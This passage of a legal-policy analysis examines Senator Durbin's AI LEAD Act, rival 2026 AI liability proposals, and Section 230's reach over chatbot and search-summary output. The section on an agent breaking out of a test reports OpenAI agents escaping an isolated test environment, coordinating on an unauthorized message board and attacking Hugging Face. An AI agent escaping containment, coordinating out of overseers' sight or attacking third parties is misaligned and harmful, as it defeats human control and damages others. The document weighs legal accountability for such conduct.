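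The provision would probably survive a constitutional challenge in most cases. The Constitution's ban on retroactive punishment applies to criminal law. The Supreme Court presumes that Congress does not intend civil laws to reach past conduct, but section 501 explicitly covers it. In 1976 the Court upheld a law that made coal companies compensate miners who had left the industry before Congress passed it. In 1998, however, it struck down a law that imposed heavy health care costs on a company that had left coal mining decades earlier.

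Applying the bill to past conduct would be fairer for some claims than for others. Companies already had a duty under state law to take reasonable care, so applying the bill's negligence rule to past conduct would change little. It is harder to justify retroactive strict liability for a purely financial loss that state law did not cover at the time. Congress could limit section 501 to physical injuries and death and still help the families who testified. Suits that families had already filed, like Doe's, would stay under the old law either way.

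### Foreign developers

A foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States before making an AI system available there. The agent would accept service of process, the delivery of court papers that begins a lawsuit. The developer would send the Attorney General the agent's name, address and written acceptance, and report any change within 15 days. The Attorney General would keep a public registry of agents and could ask a court to bar a developer that had not named an agent from deploying its systems.

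The drafting of the agent requirement could also cause trouble. The agent must be "a permanent resident of the United States", which in immigration law means a noncitizen with a green card. The sponsors presumably meant anyone who lives in the country permanently. Because the bill defines an AI system so broadly, the duty to appoint an agent would also fall on a hobbyist in Denmark whose app recommends recipes.

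Naming an agent would save an injured person months of trying to deliver papers abroad, but it would not ensure that a foreign court enforced an American judgment. If the injured person could not hold the developer to account, an American company that built its service on the foreign model could have to pay instead. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves, because the company might never have dealt with the developer and might be unable to sue it.

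### An AI agent that breaks out of a test

Chatbot injuries involve products that companies have released, but in July 2026, OpenAI was still testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported that the agents had escaped a supposedly isolated testing environment. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

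The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply here because prosecutors must prove that the unauthorized access was intentional, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring a charge under the law as it stands. Lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks a company could have claimed ignorance the first time, but not after several such incidents.

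Liability under the AI LEAD Act does not depend on intent, and the act's definitions cover much of what happened. Developers include companies that design AI systems for their own use, and harm includes financial and reputational injury. Design includes testing, so a poorly isolated test could count as careless design. After the first escape, a developer would find it hard to argue that another was unforeseeable.

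Even so, Hugging Face probably could not sue under the bill. Section 301 gives the right to sue to individuals and their legal representatives, classes of individuals, the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general. It does not mention companies, and it provides for damages "on behalf of individuals". But the bill's definition of a claimant covers any person, including a corporation, and the title of section 101 refers to harm to a "business or consumer". A court might conclude that Congress forgot to list companies, but it would have to add them to a quite specific list. The bakery that relied on a faulty spreadsheet would have the same problem. Its owner could sue over her own losses, but the bakery itself might not be able to sue if she had incorporated it.

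An attorney general or a person whose data the agents had exposed could sue over the attack, but the claims would be hard to win. Strict liability requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the agents. A claim of careless design requires proof of a safer alternative at that same time. A claimant could argue that this requirement makes sense only for products on the market, or that she need not prove an alternative because the design was manifestly unreasonable. The other claims would fail because OpenAI had promised Hugging Face nothing and a warning to users would not have stopped the agents. OpenAI would not be liable as a deployer either, because testing its own agents is neither misuse nor an unauthorized modification.

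Congress could fix both problems by adding companies to section 301 and by judging a product from its first use, including use in a test. Without those changes, the bill would cover an agent that a customer had bought and set running, but probably not one that escaped before release. Hugging Face might have a better chance with an ordinary negligence claim under state law, which Ohm also suggested as a way to hold AI companies accountable.

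### State law

The bill would leave that negligence claim in place. Section 304 would override state law only where it conflicts with the act, and would let states adopt stronger protections that align with "harm prevention, accountability, and transparency". Leake & Andersson call the result a safety net of minimal protection. They count about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025.

A state could therefore let claimants win without proving a safer alternative design. It could not shield a developer from the federal claim by declaring compliance with a state safety code sufficient, because the act treats compliance only as evidence. A state law that held clinics liable for careless use of an AI system would be a closer case. It would give patients more protection, but a clinic could argue that it conflicts with the act's rule requiring courts to dismiss blameless deployers. The patient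 would have the better argument, because that rule covers only suits brought under the act.

This arrangement protects victims better than a single national rule that states could not exceed. But it weakens the sponsors' claim that the bill would make outcomes more predictable, because companies would have to follow a new federal law and still keep track of every state's law.

### The rival proposals of 2026

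By autumn 2026, Durbin's belief that liability makes AI safer had support in the Trump administration. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, say that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an AI agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, yet nobody would be liable under current law.

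Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, whereas Durbin's bill would let states pass stricter ones. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear how much state liability law would survive or whether an injured person could sue over a breach of the design duty. Blocking a release could prevent a disaster that damages could not repair, but a bill limited to catastrophic risks from the most advanced models would do little for a family whose child was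 harmed by an ordinary companion chatbot.

Hawley's newer proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is closer to the Hugging Face case. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would amend the federal hacking law to impose civil and criminal liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news summary by 葉 (2026), lists the main terms. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause damage. The U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. The hacking law already lets companies sue over some losses, so Hugging Face might also be able to sue if the new civil liability works through that provision. The standard for developers is close to negligence, and unlike Durbin's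 tests for defects, it does not depend on whether the developer has sold anything. The summary does not mention displacing state law.

Graham (2026) reported on October 1, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that Hawley and Murphy had introduced the bill. A day later, LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* described the bill as planned. LaCasse also reported that Ohm urged Congress to let consumers sue over cyberattacks by AI agents, with strict liability for serious physical injury or death.

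Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act in October. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for people harmed by an AI system that somebody else was using to sue the developer. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Durbin's bill also includes strict liability, but a claimant would have to prove that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

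An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, would also move AI regulation toward product liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would displace certain state AI rules but allow states to provide greater protection. Durbin's approach could therefore become law as part of a larger bill, even if his own bill never passes.

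### Where the bill stands

The text of the AI LEAD Act names Hawley as the only cosponsor at introduction, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no action after the referral to the Judiciary Committee. Unless Congress passes it first, the bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends and Durbin leaves the Senate.

Hawley is the obvious person to reintroduce the AI LEAD Act, since his term runs until 2031 and he still makes the same argument. At a hearing he chaired on September 30, 2026, he said of AI agents that "they're a product" and that the people who made a reckless one should be responsible for the damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He would probably want a Democratic partner, possibly Murphy or Richard Blumenthal, who has cosponsored Hawley's bill to test advanced AI systems. In a new version, they could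 also add companies to section 301 and cover agents that escape before their developer sells them.

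## Section 230 and Durbin's other bills on online harm

The AI LEAD Act does not mention Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online services from many suits over what their users post. An AI company sued under the act could still raise Section 230 as a defense. That defense would probably fail if a chatbot generated the harmful words itself, but it would have a better chance if the AI system repeated what someone else wrote.

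### What the immunity covers

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "any information provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can meet that definition for the same post, so a service that helped create the unlawful part can lose its protection even if a user wrote the rest.

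Section 230 can protect a company even after repeated warnings. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, described a mother who complains three times that bullies are using an app to torment her child. The company never answers, the child commits suicide, and the mother cannot sue (the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024)). The law's exceptions include federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims.

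Judges have been narrowing Section 230 immunity without waiting for Congress. In April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts refused to apply it to the state's claim that Meta designed Instagram to make children use it compulsively, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026). Meta has kept raising the defense. It asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out K.G.M.'s verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports.

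In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Section 230 is a defense against liability and doesn't give companies a right to avoid a lawsuit altogether. A company that loses on this point in the trial court therefore cannot appeal immediately, as Cope explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases as early as possible. The ruling also removes one source of delay for claimants with good cases.

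### A post, a chatbot's reply and a search summary

Suppose a Facebook user falsely writes that a dentist drugs his patients. The dentist can sue the user, but Section 230 blocks a defamation suit against Meta, because the user supplied the claim. Meta usually keeps this protection even if it promotes the post. In March 2026 a court accepted Meta's defense in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where victims of an investment scam complained that Facebook's algorithms had amplified the fraudulent ads. But a federal appeals court in Philadelphia had ruled against TikTok on a similar question in 2024. A platform also keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's description of a 2024 ruling in *Ryan v. X Corp.*

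If a chatbot invents an accusation against the dentist in answer to a user's question, the company's model supplied the accusation, so there is no other content provider to blame. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it doesn't protect AI output. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court argument in 2023, GZERO Media reported. Character.AI had not raised the defense in the litigation that Fortune (2025) covered, and an expert told the magazine that Section 230 "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content.

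An AI company could respond that a chatbot only remixes other people's words from its training data. A commentary in Daily Journal argues that this defense should fail when the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It cites law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that human speech also rearranges words people have encountered before.

The nearest American rulings concern advertising. *Bouck v. Meta*, also decided in March 2026, arose from Facebook ads for a scheme to inflate Chinese penny stocks. The court refused to apply Section 230 because the investors alleged that Meta's AI tools were "literally" generating the ads' images and text, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The judge had to assume that the allegation was true, and other courts need not follow the decision. The court later dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced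 the investors' claims, according to a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). Still, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes a wider reluctance among judges to apply the immunity to generative AI at this early stage.

The hardest case is an AI search summary that repeats a lie from a third party's website. Suppose a blogger falsely accuses the dentist, and the summary rewords the accusation at the top of the results. The search company would argue that the falsehood came entirely from the blogger. It could cite a 2016 appeals court decision that protected Google when its automated search excerpts ran unrelated phrases together and made a man look like a sex offender. The dentist would answer that the company wrote new text instead of copying an excerpt, so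 it is responsible "in part". He could cite a ruling against LiveRamp, a data company, discussed in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* on Eric Goldman's blog. The court treated LiveRamp as the content provider of the dossiers in its marketplace.

A Munich court applying German law has held Google liable for an AI summary, which it treated as Google's own content. The summary falsely linked two publishers to scams, and none of the websites it cited made that connection, according to Glyn Moody's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims In Its AI Overviews* (Techdirt, 2026). Those facts made liability easier to establish. An American court could reach the same result if a summary added a false detail or presented a blogger's suspicion as fact. Section 230 would be a serious obstacle if the summary restated the blogger's claim accurately and named him as the source.

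The Section 230 defense would be weak in the earlier example of the suicidal boy, because the company's chatbot wrote the replies and the company left out the crisis referral. But the bill defines AI systems broadly enough to include search summaries and the algorithms that recommend users' posts. Congress could settle the question by stating in the bill that Section 230 does not limit claims under it. Hawley proposed a similar change in 2023, in a bill to exclude generative AI from the immunity.

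### What Durbin told Sam Altman

Graham told his story about the bullied child at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a witness. Durbin, then chairman of the full committee, said that with Section 230 Congress had decided to "absolve the industry from liability for a period of time". The law never had an end date, though Durbin later sponsored a bill that would give it one. He said the results of Section 230 included child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales, and that he didn't want to "repeat that mistake again".

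Durbin reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 did not apply to generative AI, and asked what lawmakers could learn from the law's history. Altman said he did not yet know the right answer, but thought the technology needed a new framework that placed much of the responsibility on developers and some on users and businesses building on the tools. When Graham pressed him, Altman said he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework". His answer helped the senators politically, but it would not stop OpenAI's lawyers from using Section 230 as a defense in court.

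At the hearing, Durbin had not yet settled on lawsuits as the main remedy. He marveled that large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them", and paraphrased their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He doubted that Congress could respond quickly or expertly enough, and asked which federal agency could. He hoped for a new American agency but worried that it would have no power over AI developed abroad. Two years later, the AI LEAD Act relied on courts and attorneys general instead of a new agency.

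In January 2024 Durbin called the heads of Discord, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X before the committee. His office later said the hearing showed an "immediate need for Congress to act" on the child safety bills the committee had already approved.

### The Sunset Section 230 Act

Graham and Durbin introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act (S. 3546) on December 17, 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546*, although Durbin's press release is dated December 18. They have eight cosponsors, and the ten senators are split evenly between Republicans and Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment. It offers no replacement, and most of its text removes references to Section 230 from other laws.

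Durbin hopes that the companies will negotiate a compromise. In his office's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), he predicted that the two-year deadline would "force Big Tech to come to the table", and said that if it did not, the bill would open the courtroom to victims. At present, a company can lobby against every proposed reform and keep its immunity. Under the bill, a company that blocked a compromise would lose its immunity after two years. Richard Blumenthal, another sponsor, described this as a choice to "negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever".

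The threat works only if companies believe Congress would let the deadline pass, and they may expect an extension instead. Congress would also have to agree on a replacement, which would be hard to write because the sponsors want different things. Durbin complains that platforms leave up material that harms children, while Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complains in the same press release that platforms use Section 230 to "censor conservative voices".

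Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticized the *Garcia* ruling, told The Washington Times (2026) that if the talks failed, platforms might remove vast amounts of lawful material, stop moderating and leave their services to trolls, or shut down conversations between users. These predictions have a basis in earlier court rulings. In 1991 a federal court found the online service CompuServe not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 largely to remove that penalty for moderating.

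The sponsors answer that the law protected a young industry that has since matured. Durbin told the newspaper that "its usefulness has long since passed", and Amy Klobuchar argued that people should be able to sue these companies as they can sue over nearly any other product. This is a fair argument on behalf of someone injured by Meta, but it is a weaker answer to Goldman, because repeal would also expose hobby forums and small websites that could not pay for a trial and would have little say in the negotiations. The First Amendment would still limit some claims, but a small site would have to pay lawyers to raise that defense.

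Durbin's press release also overstates the need for repeal by saying that Section 230 prevents victims from suing social media companies. K.G.M. won her verdict within four months of the release. Repeal would help victims most when their complaint is plainly about what other users posted, and it would remove the doubt about whether Section 230 covers AI search summaries. It would change little for people harmed by a chatbot's own replies.

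The bill went to the Commerce Committee, on which Durbin does not sit, and Quiver Quantitative lists no action after that. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The DEFIANCE Act

Durbin's bill on sexual deepfakes has advanced further, perhaps because it mainly targets individuals. Under the DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837), a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. Claimants would have to show that they had not consented and that the defendant knew this or recklessly ignored it. Defendants could not avoid liability by labeling the image as fake.

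A successful claimant could choose fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. She would then not have to put a dollar value on her humiliation. Alternatively, she could claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. She would have 10 years to sue from discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later, so a girl who found a classmate's deepfake of her at 14 could sue until she was 28.

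The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, supports the bill because it targets the people who make and spread the images rather than platforms. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to an earlier version in 2024 because she thought platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could still face many lawsuits. The bill does not amend Section 230, which would give a platform a strong defense if a user had made the image elsewhere. A company whose own AI tool generated the image would have a weaker defense, but the claimant would still have to prove what the company knew.

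The Senate passed the earlier version in July 2024 and the current one on January 13, 2026. The House has not voted on it. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) repeats a claim from unnamed sources that Republican leaders held the bill back to deny a victory to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its Democratic champion in the House. That claim is weak evidence of their motives. OpenAI has urged the House to pass the bill. Supporters, including Paris Hilton, were still asking for a vote in November, according to CBS News's *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026).

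### The STOP CSAM Act

Durbin and Hawley reintroduced the STOP CSAM Act in 2025. The bill would let victims sue an online service or app store for intentionally, knowingly or recklessly hosting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), making it available, or promoting or assisting child sexual exploitation, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026). Recklessness usually means being aware of a serious risk and disregarding it.

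The Chinese edition of that article, *美國國防授權法案協商中的 STOP CSAM Act 與端對端加密* (2026), adds that a victim could recover actual losses or $300,000, plus legal fees and possibly punitive damages, with no time limit on suing. The bill also states that Section 230 cannot be used to limit these suits, a provision the AI LEAD Act lacks.

The main objection concerns end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. EFF fears that a court could call a messaging service reckless for carrying material it cannot see, and that companies would weaken encryption to avoid the risk. The bill would bar courts from holding a company liable solely because it uses encryption, but would let them admit its use of encryption as evidence of intent. A company accused of knowingly or recklessly hosting the material could also defend itself by proving that it could not remove the material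 without compromising encryption. EFF replies that the company would have to prove this at trial, after paying most of the costs of the case. This seriously weakens the protection for small services.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, and Hawley announced in July 2026 that he had added it to the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to Mullin (2026) in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*. The House version does not include the right to sue. Negotiators had not published a final text by December 5, and Mullin expected a vote the following week. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that Durbin has urged Congress to pass the defense bill before the session ends because "protecting children is an important part of it".

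On November 16, Durbin and Hawley introduced another bill, for cases where a minor was harmed online. It would stop companies from using arbitration clauses agreed to before the dispute arose. The law professor Myriam Gilles told a hearing the next day that victims would have "a right in name only" if companies could force their cases into secret arbitration, according to Mollenkamp. Roblox, the gaming platform at the center of that hearing, replied that a legal position on arbitration is not a measure of a company's safety record. Because the bill expressly names arbitration, it could help families in Jane Doe's position, for whom the AI LEAD Act's ban on restrictive contract terms might not be enough.
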